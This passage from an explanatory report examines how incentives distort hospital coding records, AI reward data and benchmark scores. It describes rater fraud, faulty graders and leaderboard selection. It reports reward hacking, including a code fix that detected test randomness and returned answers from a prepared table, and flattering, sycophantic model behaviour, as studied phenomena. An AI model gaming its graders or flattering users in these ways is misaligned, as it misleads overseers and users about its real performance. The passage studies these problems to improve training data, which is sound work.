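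Reports from vendors and health systems describe larger changes. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, cite one Virginia health system where diagnoses that count towards risk scores rose by 14% per visit, and a cancer network where the diagnoses doctors documented per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports a finding by the Peterson Health Technology Institute that one system gained $1,004 a month per provider, about four times the San Francisco figure. These are individual cases, and companies tend to publicise their best results. However, Axios reports that insurers and providers in a working group at the institute agreed that coding intensity had risen as scribes spread, particularly in 2025.

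The insurers' own evidence on inpatient stays comes from *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), which analysed claims from Blue Cross Blue Shield plans between April 2022 and March 2025. It singled out anaemia from blood loss after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the payment and that doctors often treat with a transfusion.

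| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anaemia recorded, hospitals with fast growth | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Transfusion, hospitals with fast growth | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Anaemia recorded, other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusion, other hospitals | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The fast-growth hospitals recorded about 5 cases of anaemia for each transfusion in 2022 and about 10 in 2025. Other hospitals recorded between 7 and 8 throughout. Wennberg and colleagues did not know which hospitals used AI, so their argument that AI tools contributed depends on the timing and concentration of the growth. They work for the insurers that pay these bills, so they have an interest in the answer. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that in September 2026 the insurers' association estimated the extra cost of AI-assisted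 billing at $942 million over two years.

### Could the fuller notes be more accurate?

The companies that sell these tools reply that the tools correct years of under-documentation. A source quoted by HFMA, an association of healthcare finance managers, argues that many of them find conditions that were already in the patient's record but that hospitals had coded inconsistently. Dai and colleagues agree that busy doctors often leave out long-standing illnesses. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) points out that coding rules have also changed. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* found a shift towards higher-level visit codes at six health systems that use AI scribes, and judged that the likely reason was fuller documentation under the rules. That comparison began in 2018, several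 years before AI scribes were common, so it can't isolate their effect.

The anaemia figures partly support this reply. The fast-growth hospitals began with half the recorded rate of the others, so they may well have been missing cases. But if they had only been catching up, their rate should have levelled off near 8%. Instead, it rose to 12.3%.

One insurer audited patients' charts at a hospital system where the share of maternity patients with recorded anaemia had risen from 2.9% in 2022 to 23.5% in 2024, some of the fastest growth in the country. The insurer and its own obstetrician found that fewer than 20% of the audited cases met the clinical criteria. If those cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of maternity patients had anaemia by those criteria, and the 2024 figure was at least five times too high. The 2022 figure may have been somewhat too low. The insurer picked an extreme case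 and had money at stake, so the result can't be applied to other hospitals.

The San Francisco study and the anaemia audit may both be right, because doctors at one academic centre may use these tools differently from billing departments elsewhere. Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are leading a nationwide study of scribes and coding, which should provide stronger evidence.

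### What later models would learn

More complete notes could improve a model if every record were equally complete, but mixing old records with new ones, or records from hospitals with and without AI tools, causes problems. The longer claim form of 2011 also made old and new records differ, but most hospitals switched to it at about the same time. Each hospital adopts AI tools on its own date, so a developer can't correct for them with a single cut-off date. Uneven adoption could also affect the readmission penalty, because a hospital that adopts the tools early may raise its expected readmissions relative to other hospitals.

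Some tools also help produce the labels used to train their successors. Suppose a coding tool suggests anaemia for a new mother with slightly low haemoglobin, and a busy coder accepts it. The next tool then learns from this claim that such patients have anaemia. If the developer measures accuracy by how often coders agree with the tool, the score will be high even if the diagnosis is wrong. GAO mentions a developer that reported more than 95% accuracy, but that figure means little unless we know who decided which codes were correct.

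False entries also remove a safeguard that the readmission records had, because the recorded risk is no longer a minimum for the true risk.

Insurers' responses change the records again. Since October 2025, Cigna has automatically lowered many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly support the higher one, according to Dai and colleagues. The level the doctor billed can now differ from the level the insurer paid for the same visit, so a developer has to know which one the data contain.

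### Which records held up better

The studies measured distortion differently, but most of their results can be converted into the share of events or entries affected. For the severity levels and nursing-facility diagnoses, that share includes all entries that would not have been made under the earlier coding habits, and some of those entries are accurate.

| Record | What the recorder gains from | Approximate share affected |
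|---|---|---|
| Readmissions | Fewer recorded returns | 9% of returns recorded only as observation |
| School tests in Chicago | Higher scores | At least 4–5% of classrooms |
| Top severity level, 2019 | More entries | Up to 20% of entries |
| Selected nursing-facility diagnoses | More entries | 24–45% of entries |
| English emergency waits | Fewer long waits | Two-thirds of long waits missing, by patients' accounts |
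| Anaemia after childbirth, one extreme hospital system | More entries | More than 80% of audited entries |

This order is rough because readmissions look relatively sound, but their figure rises to 36% if emergency visits also count. The anaemia figure is also for one of the worst cases the insurers could find, and the Chicago figure covers only serious cheating.

Staff's discretion over what they record explains much of the difference. The anaemia study compares two records of the same patients from the same hospitals. Recorded anaemia rose by 8.3 percentage points, while transfusions, which require giving the patient blood, rose by 0.4. An inpatient readmission also requires a bed and a stay that the hospital can bill, and the hospital that records it is not always the one that faces the penalty. By contrast, staff can add a diagnosis such as obesity without changing the patient's care.

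In the nursing-facility study, coding changed in the records that had begun to affect payment, but a larger stake did not always bring more distortion. Private insurers paid hospitals about 2.4 times Medicare's prices in 2019, yet Crespin and colleagues found that changed coding affected 5.5% of privately insured stays and 7.6% of Medicare stays. The estimated effect on payment was similar for both groups, so hospitals may have concentrated on the more expensive private cases. Rates of changed coding differed more between states, from 3.6% of stays in New York to 14.5% in Washington, although Medicare's payment rules are national.

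Outside checks were most informative when they used evidence that the recorder did not control, such as a second test or the patients' own account of their wait. Insurers' routine checks are weaker because they compare a bill with the doctor's note. In San Francisco, insurers did not refuse more claims after doctors adopted scribe software, even though the doctors billed more. We would expect this if the extra billing was accurate, but also if the software had made the notes longer and the insurers had only the notes to check the bills against.

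## Who produces AI reward data, and what are they paid for?

Reward data are the ratings, comparisons, tests and success records used in training to mark which of a model's outputs are better. Developers buy much of this data. Raters are paid for work that a reviewer accepts, and task makers for tasks that current models tend to fail. Journalists and researchers have found many wrong labels in reward data, but no published study appears to have measured how many result from the way buyers pay.

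### How a rating changes a model

Models learn from reward data through reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a prompt, a grader (usually a reward model or a test) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model is a second model that developers fit to people's choices, because people can't read every answer a model writes in training. Raters see two answers and pick the better one. The usual assumption is that

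chance that a rater picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the fitted reward model scores A one point higher. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that score highly.

Tests skip this step. In a coding task, a fix earns 1 if it passes all the hidden tests and 0 if it does not. A common method called GRPO then compares several attempts at the same task:

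push = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training pushes the model towards each passing attempt with a strength of 1.73 and away from each failing one with a strength of 0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

| Producer | What the producer gains from | Distortion to expect | Evidence |
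|---|---|---|---|
| Raters and the firms that hire them | Accepted work, finished quickly | False entry | Known cases, but no overall rate |
| Makers of training tasks | Tasks that models usually fail | Selection of faulty tests | Error rates for free public tasks, not for purchased ones |
| Businesses that use AI agents | Depends on the contract | Reclassification of failures | None published |
| Developers whose models grade answers | High scores, but also accurate ones | Drift in what the grader accepts | Error rates, but no link to the stake |

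### Raters who let a chatbot choose

Supplying human judgement has become a large business. *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) reports that Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, had annualised gross revenue of nearly $1 billion from AI training.

Speed affects what contractors earn. One contractor told The Spinoff, a New Zealand news site, that each task had a timer, initially of up to three hours. Contractors who ran out of time were paid nothing, while those who rushed risked low scores from reviewers and removal from the project. A contractor who secretly uses a chatbot can finish in time with work that looks careful.

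Cox (2026) interviewed contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Some of these projects involve more than ten thousand people. Two contractors said that colleagues had lost their jobs for using AI, and one shared what they described as their own termination letter. Mercor, the firm that hired two of the contractors, told Cox that it bans language models and immediately removes anyone it catches using them. Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst.

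The same thing happened on a smaller project described in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), where annotators chose between two research plans. The researchers caught one annotator using a language model during a pilot, so they hid instructions in white text, which a chatbot would read if an annotator pasted in the whole task.

The most detailed report of failure at a labelling firm concerns Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine *Inc.*, which obtained internal documents. Contractors on a programme meant for experts submitted gibberish, wrong information and text from ChatGPT, and former contractors said that many still got paid. Scale AI replied that the story was full of inaccuracies and that its safeguards removed spam before it reached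 customers. It is unknown how much spam became training data. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes exposed spreadsheets that marked some contractors as "cheating", so the firm was at least tracking the problem.

When a rater submits a chatbot's answer, the entry is false because it is recorded as a person's judgement. The best evidence of how common this is comes from academic research. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, and 44 had noticed answers from language models. Six of the 44 kept those answers in their data and treated them like any others. In an earlier study that the survey cites, 34% of participants on one platform said they used language models for open-ended questions. Choosing between two answers takes less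 effort than writing one, so fewer raters may bother to use a chatbot, but those who do leave less evidence of it.

The harm depends on what replaces the honest judgement. Suppose 55% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a fifth of the raters click at random, 54% of the recorded choices still favour A. If that fifth instead follow a chatbot that always prefers B, only 44% favour A, and the reward model learns to rank B above A. As more raters use chatbots, "preferred" would come to mean "preferred by a chatbot", which is a form of coding drift. Nobody appears to have measured this in commercial reward data.

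Honest raters can also produce misleading labels, which an audit that looked only for cheating would miss. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer rating questions without holding a real opinion. In their data, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

### Training tasks that models must fail

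Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI labs and at start-ups that build training tasks. A task consists of a prompt and a grader, and typically costs between $200 and $2,000. Buyers want difficult tasks because a model learns nothing from one it always solves. But several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time, since a task it never solves may be impossible. Chakra, a company that makes tasks, puts the upper limit on the success rate at about 30% in five attempts.

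Individual contractors face similar rules. Under the *Project Proctor Fellow Onboarding Playbook*, a contractor handbook of uncertain origin, a task is acceptable only if each of two models gives at least one wrong answer. Such tasks are getting harder to find. An expert told The Information that he used to come up with three or four linguistics tasks a week that OpenAI's o3 model couldn't do, but only one or two once he was working with GPT-5.

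A model can fail a task because the task is hard, because it is an odd puzzle or because the grader is wrong. Outlier's *What it takes to catch AI when it's confidently wrong*, a page for the platform's own contractors, gives an example of an odd puzzle, listing in reverse alphabetical order fifteen mammals that can't swim. If buyers pay only for tasks that the model fails, they will also select for faulty graders. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed tasks have a grader that rejects correct answers, and the model fails 95% of those and 40% of the rest. The buyer accepts 95 faulty tasks and 360 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 10% to 21%, even if every contractor is honest.

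*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in SWE-Gym, a free public collection that pairs reports of software problems with the tests programmers wrote when they fixed them. Two AI models looked for tests that required something the report didn't mention. They then wrote an alternative fix that followed the report and ran the tests on it. The alternative fix failed the tests in 55% of the 2,001 tasks.

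Faulty tests were most common on the tasks that the model failed most. In the team's training sample, 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved had tests that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. On one task, adding a missing sentence to the problem report raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight.

The verdicts depend on an AI's judgement of which fixes are reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect test conditions without seeing the verdicts. For 33 of them, both agreed that the report and the code did not settle the detail the test required. The true rate may therefore be somewhat below 55%, but the gap between never-solved and sometimes-solved tasks also appeared in labels that human annotators made for another study.

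The programmers wrote SWE-Gym's tests to check their own code, not to defeat a model, so SWE-Gym is not evidence of gaming. No public audit appears to have measured faulty graders in the tasks that labs buy, so only the incentive is documented for those tasks.

A minimum success rate removes faulty tasks that a model never solves, but these do little harm beyond wasting computing time, because every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing. The harm comes from faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves. One task was to add a warning about an outdated kind of input, with no wording specified. All eight attempts added a warning, but only the two that reproduced the original programmers' sentence passed. Their scores were 1.73 standard deviations above the average of the eight, so training pushed the model towards that sentence, although fixing the problem didn't require it.

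About a fifth of the groups of attempts the model learned from were on faulty tasks that it sometimes solved. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two sets of problems than models trained on the original tasks. Dropping the never-solved tasks brought no gain on average. Each result is an average of only three training runs, and scores from individual runs overlapped.

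Tests can also accept wrong fixes. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 873 fixes from the training data of an open coding model. All had passed their tests but differed from the reference fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9% to be wrong, and 5.4% in a second collection. One fix detected the random numbers used in the test and returned answers from a prepared table. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, 26% of a small model's distinct passing fixes were wrong. The two audits used different models, tasks and definitions, so neither audit's results can be generalised to all coding data.

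### Businesses and developers as graders

Businesses that use AI agents can record whether the agents did their job. Barber and Denain report that labs have formed partnerships with companies such as Shopify, Stripe and Benchling, and that these partnerships probably help to create training tasks, though the terms aren't public.

Suppose a shop pays a supplier for each complaint that the supplier's AI agent resolves, and the supplier keeps the log. The supplier could count a customer who gives up as a success. If she complains again, it could open a new case instead of marking the first one as a failure, much as a hospital can classify a returning patient's stay as observation instead of a readmission. If the shop kept the log, it would save money by recording fewer successes. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured either distortion, so both are still predictions based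 on the incentives.

Developers also use language models to grade answers, and these graders make many mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of automatic graders. On one set of mathematics problems, a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones. A simple rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones.

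A grader's errors can also change during training. In one study in the review, an unchanged grader caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Its approval became weaker evidence that an answer was correct, which resembles coding drift.

A developer benefits from high scores when it reports progress to managers or customers. It also has a strong reason to want accurate scores, because training with a lenient grader will produce a worse model. A hospital isn't harmed in this way when its billing data makes someone else's model worse. The error rates in the review come from studies of technical weaknesses, and none of those studies links the rates to what a developer stands to gain or lose.

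### When raters have no money at stake

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this partly to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users earned nothing by pressing them, so they had no financial reason to misreport. Their ratings were probably a fairly accurate record of whether they liked an answer, but people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one.

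The rating had never fully matched the true outcome, which was whether the answer helped the user. Because the rating's meaning didn't change, this error isn't reclassification, selection, coding drift or false entry. OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because they relied on similar evidence. In a trial, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It also had no specific test for flattery.

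The ratings may not have been the main cause of the flattery. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how it used memory and newer data, and thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company had a commercial interest in pleasing users, but the raters were unpaid and had no stake, so changes to rater pay would not have prevented the problem.

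### How training finds the wrong labels

A 1% error in the labels usually does little harm to an ordinary prediction model. It can do much more in reinforcement learning, because training changes which answers the model writes and so how often the error occurs. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gave an early formal account of an AI agent that receives a reward that may differ from the true one. If a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward in some situation, the agent will seek out that situation even if its true reward is low.

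Suppose a model's answers have an average true value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model ranks nearly all of them correctly. One answer in a hundred has a true value of −2 but contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above any answer without the phrase. The developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Answers generated | Chance of keeping an overrated answer | Average true value of the answer kept |
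|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.20 |
| 100 | 63% | −0.35 |
| 500 | 99% | −1.97 |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. Choosing among ten answers helps because it usually picks a good one, but choosing among 500 almost always picks an answer that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

Everitt and colleagues proposed two partial remedies. The first gives the agent richer data, so that it has other evidence about which rewards are wrong. The second adds randomness, so that the agent doesn't always pursue the highest reward. In the example, if the developer generates 100 answers and picks one at random from the ten with the highest scores, the chance of keeping an overrated answer falls from 63% to 10%, and the average true value rises to about 1.4.

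*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured the same rise and fall. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a "gold-standard" reward model as the truth. They trained other reward models on its choices, then optimised answers to score well on those models. The gold-standard score improved at first and later declined, which they called over-optimisation.

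For reinforcement learning, their results fit the curve

true gain = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how far the trained model has moved from the original, and α and β depend on the reward model and its data. The gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so it starts to fall sooner when β is larger relative to α. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

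Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that, in a simplified setting, M comparisons can raise the true score by at most √(2 log(1 + 2M)) standard deviations, assuming all of them are relevant to the prompt. This limit grows slowly with more data, from 3.9 standard deviations for a thousand comparisons to 5.4 for a million, and it applies even when every rater is honest.

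### Errors that a model can exploit

Random errors do less harm than this might suggest. In the notation used for readmissions, a correct answer earns a reward with probability 1 − r and a wrong one with probability f. The model learns from the difference, 1 − r − f. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) concludes that random errors mainly slow learning as long as this difference is positive, and that the model gets worse when it is negative. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) found that random errors of up to 20%, applied to whole groups of attempts, lowered scores on coding tasks by about one percentage point, though given the uncertainty the loss could be larger. All three work at Handshake AI, whose parent company sells training data, so they have an interest in the answer.

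Errors that follow a pattern can be far worse because the model can learn the pattern. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) in which a checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". The model's success rate on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with an accurate checker. When a checker rejected correct answers in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving, though its training took longer.

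These experiments suggest that accepting wrong answers is more dangerous than rejecting correct ones. Zhang and colleagues got a different result on SWE-Gym. Training improved when they dealt with tests that rejected correct fixes, but it did not detectably improve when they added tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong fixes. The model may not have found a reliable way to exploit the loose tests, since the new tests would have rejected about 19% of its passing fixes throughout training, with no clear rise. The new tests also missed most of the wrong fixes.

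A rater who clicks at random is less of a threat to the validity of labels than one who always prefers the longer answer, or than a test that requires a particular sentence. When producers have a stake in the labels, their errors tend to follow a pattern, because people who want to save time or meet a quota repeat whatever works.

### Where the hospital comparison fails

Reward data are easier to correct than hospital records. A developer can show the same two answers to another rater or run new tests on a saved fix, whereas nobody can go back to 2012 and decide again whether a returning patient needed a bed. Rajan's checks on the 873 coding fixes cost about $46 in AI model fees. Developers still have to decide what to recheck, and a second rater won't help if both raters share the same bias.

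Developers can also replace the suppliers of their reward data, whereas Medicare can't easily do without hospitals. Google stopped working with Scale AI, although Landymore links this to Meta's purchase of 49% of the firm rather than to spam. A new supplier that pays its contractors the same way would probably have similar problems.

Feedback can also reach AI developers much sooner than it reaches hospitals. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering model four days after starting to release it, while Medicare bases each year's readmission penalty on records that are years old. But users could easily notice the flattery. The faulty tests in SWE-Gym were harder to notice, and researchers were already training models on them before the 2026 audit.

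In another respect, reward data are more fragile than hospital records, because both the producer and the model respond to them. A task maker learns what the buyer will accept, and the model then learns what the task maker's grader will accept. The model made 10,240 attempts in each SWE-Gym training run, and could have found a fault in a test on any of them.

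## How do incentives distort benchmark answers and scores?

The answer key, the choice of which results to publish and the rules for running the test can all distort benchmark scores. Wrong answer keys have mostly made strong models look weaker than they are, while publishing the best of many results makes them look stronger.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that people use to compare models. Many benchmarks resemble the training tasks that AI labs buy, and they can contain the same faults. A faulty grader changes what a model learns to do in training, and in a benchmark it changes what people believe the model can do, and so which model they buy or release. Several parties have a stake in the result, since benchmark makers may pay question writers for questions that the models get wrong, and developers win customers with high scores.

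### Questions that had to defeat the models

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the labelling firm Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. It has 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanity's Last Exam* that they offered $500,000 in prizes to experts who wrote questions that the leading models could not answer. Reviewers then checked the questions the models had failed to answer, but did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than about five minutes.

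A question with a wrong official answer will usually defeat even a model that knows the right one, so this filter favours such questions, just as it favours faulty graders in training tasks. Let w be the share of submitted questions with a wrong official answer, F the chance that the models miss such a question, and s the chance that they get a sound question right. The share of wrong answers among the accepted questions is then

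wF / (wF + (1 − w)(1 − s))

Suppose 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and the models miss 95% of those.

| Models' success on sound questions | Accepted questions with a wrong official answer |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6% |
| 60% | 11% |
| 90% | 33% |
| 99% | 83% |

The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer sound questions pass the filter. Reviewers can remove some of the bad questions, but a five-minute check is least likely to catch errors in questions that take an expert hours to answer.

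In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, checked the text-only biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that published research directly contradicted 29% of the official answers (95% confidence interval about 25% to 33%). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. Theory suggests it would not be a gas at room temperature. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis.

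FutureHouse blamed the high error rate on how the benchmark's makers had rewarded questions. The rate fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because hard questions may contain more mistakes under any reward scheme. A direct test would compare the error rate among accepted questions with the rate among questions the models answered correctly. An answer that conflicts with a published paper may still be right, since papers can be wrong.

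In a later version of their paper, Phan and colleagues replied with their own reviews, which estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of questions across the whole benchmark and 18% in a set of biology, chemistry and health questions. The 18% rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% therefore comes from how many experts must object, and even 18% is high for a test of expert knowledge.

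If 18% of official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores about 82%. The errors also shrink differences between models. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly scores 78%, and one that answers 85% correctly scores 70%, so a ten-point gap becomes eight. A score of 90% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match many of the wrong official answers, perhaps after seeing them in training.

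Several cleaner versions of the exam now exist. FutureHouse released a vetted subset of the biology and chemistry questions. The exam's makers started HLE-Rolling, which they keep revising, and in 2026 released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. The testing firm Artificial Analysis includes HLE-Diamond in its current index and lists the original exam among its legacy tests, according to its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

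A model's scores on the original benchmark and on HLE-Diamond can differ because the official answers are better or because the mix of questions has changed, so they don't form one series. Corrected scores will also be slightly too high if reviewers recheck only the questions that strong models miss. Reviewers will then find wrong official answers where the models are right, but overlook those where the models make the same mistake as the question writer.

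Physics benchmarks have similar faults. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) had experts audit six benchmarks and found flaws in all of them, including wrong reference solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. As a result, the benchmarks substantially understated how well leading models solve clearly posed problems. In many cases, a model's correct solution was compared with a wrong reference. The experts had to use their judgement to repair the flaws, so scores before and after the repairs may not be strictly comparable. On CritPt, one of the six, they could review only 56 of 70 challenges because few people knew the subfields well enough.

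The audit suggests that such errors are hard to eliminate as benchmarks grow, and does not link them to anyone's pay. Prizes for questions that models get wrong can add wrong answers to a benchmark, but benchmarks of expert-written questions evidently contain many wrong answers even without such prizes.

### Publishing the best of many tries

A developer can also raise a score by choosing what to publish, even if every label is correct. On the website Chatbot Arena, users ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the same kind of formula that developers use to fit reward models. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

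*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most during the period studied. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

Suppose a developer submits several identical copies of one model. Their scores will differ because each copy faces different voters and questions. If a copy gets n votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error of its score is about 347/√n points, or about 16 points after 500 votes and 6 after 3,000. The table shows how far, on average, the best copy's score exceeds the model's true level.

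| Copies tested | Gain with 500 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 5 |
| 10 | 24 | 10 |
| 27 | 31 | 13 |

Singh and colleagues confirmed on the real site that submitting several versions can help even if the models are identical or nearly so. In their simulations, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, far more than in the table. A gain that large requires the ten scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points. Luck alone would produce that much spread only if each version got about 30 votes.

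Most of a gain that large would therefore come from real differences between the versions. Suppose their true levels have a standard deviation of 60 points, and luck in the voting adds random error with a standard deviation of 25 points. The highest-scoring of ten versions will then score about 100 points above the average version, of which 85 points are real and 15 are luck. If the site scores that version again on new votes, its lead should shrink to about 85 points.

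The remaining 85 points can still mislead people who compare companies. A company that submits one version has only one chance at a high score, so the ranking partly reflects how many versions each company could afford to build and was allowed to test. A version that wins votes by being chatty also has a real advantage on the site, but it may be no better at a customer's work.

The model a company enters on a leaderboard can differ substantially from the one it releases. Meta's highly ranked Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the publicly downloadable version later ranked much lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was customised.

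The operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They said they had published information about testing unreleased models since March 2024 and invited every developer to submit more such models. They argued that one company's choice to run more tests does not mean they treat another unfairly, and that publishing scores for models the public cannot try makes no sense.

An open invitation addresses part of the complaint if small companies really can submit as many versions as large ones. The statistical problem remains whenever someone publishes the highest of several uncertain scores as a measurement of one model. The operators could keep the unreleased versions anonymous and still state how many each company had tested. Readers could then judge whether a small lead reflects skill or luck from testing many versions.

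Like the job-training agencies' reports, each published Arena score can be true. The distortion comes from the results that stay out of sight.

### One model, two scores

The rules for running a test can change a score more than any of these choices. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard setup. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people.

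The two setups differ in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard setup gives models from every company the same minimal interface. A model must decide what to write in its visible notes, which it carries through the game. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the history gets long, this setup replaces old material with a summary (compaction).

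GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% when it had to manage its own notes through an interface common to all models, and 100% when it played with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Researchers need the first score to compare models under equal conditions, but the second may be more useful to customers who will use the model through OpenAI's own software.

OpenAI had objected to the standard setup in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to interpret the game afresh each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When they kept the reasoning and used compaction, the model's score on the public games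 rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, answered that a standard method without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. Both sides have a reasonable case. A common interface treats companies equally in one sense, but a model trained on the assumption that it would remember its reasoning loses more points under it. Adapting the interface removes that handicap, but the score then measures the model and its software together.

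ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series, suggest that memory caused most of the gap. In the standard setup, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning effort setting. In the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. It could evidently solve nearly all the games once it retained its earlier reasoning. The best adapted run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best standard run.

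The choice of setup can decide which company leads. In Faisal's figures for the standard setup, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%. The table in ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 figure per model, with GPT-6.2 first at 100%, Google's best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, at 99.09%, and Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

That table also mixes results from the two setups. Its 7.78% for GPT-5.6 is the standard score, while its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapted one. A reader comparing the two would conclude that OpenAI's models gained 92 points between July and September. In the standard setup alone, the gain was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still a large improvement, but more than a third of the apparent gain came from the change of setup.

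None of this implies misconduct. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize published both of GPT-6 Astra's scores on the day the model launched, and the foundation has promised to label the setup for each result on its leaderboard. But a company has an obvious reason to quote the higher score, and a score usually reaches more people than its label does. A later researcher who collects headline scores may then mistake a change in setup for a change in ability, much as a change in Medicare's counting rules can look like a change in care.

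### Correct fixes that fail the test

Programming benchmarks use tests as labels, and those tests can have the same faults as the ones in the SWE-Gym training tasks. OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to avoid these faults. It contains 500 real software problems, selected after 93 developers had screened a larger set for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Its scores became some of the main numbers that companies quoted when they launched a model.

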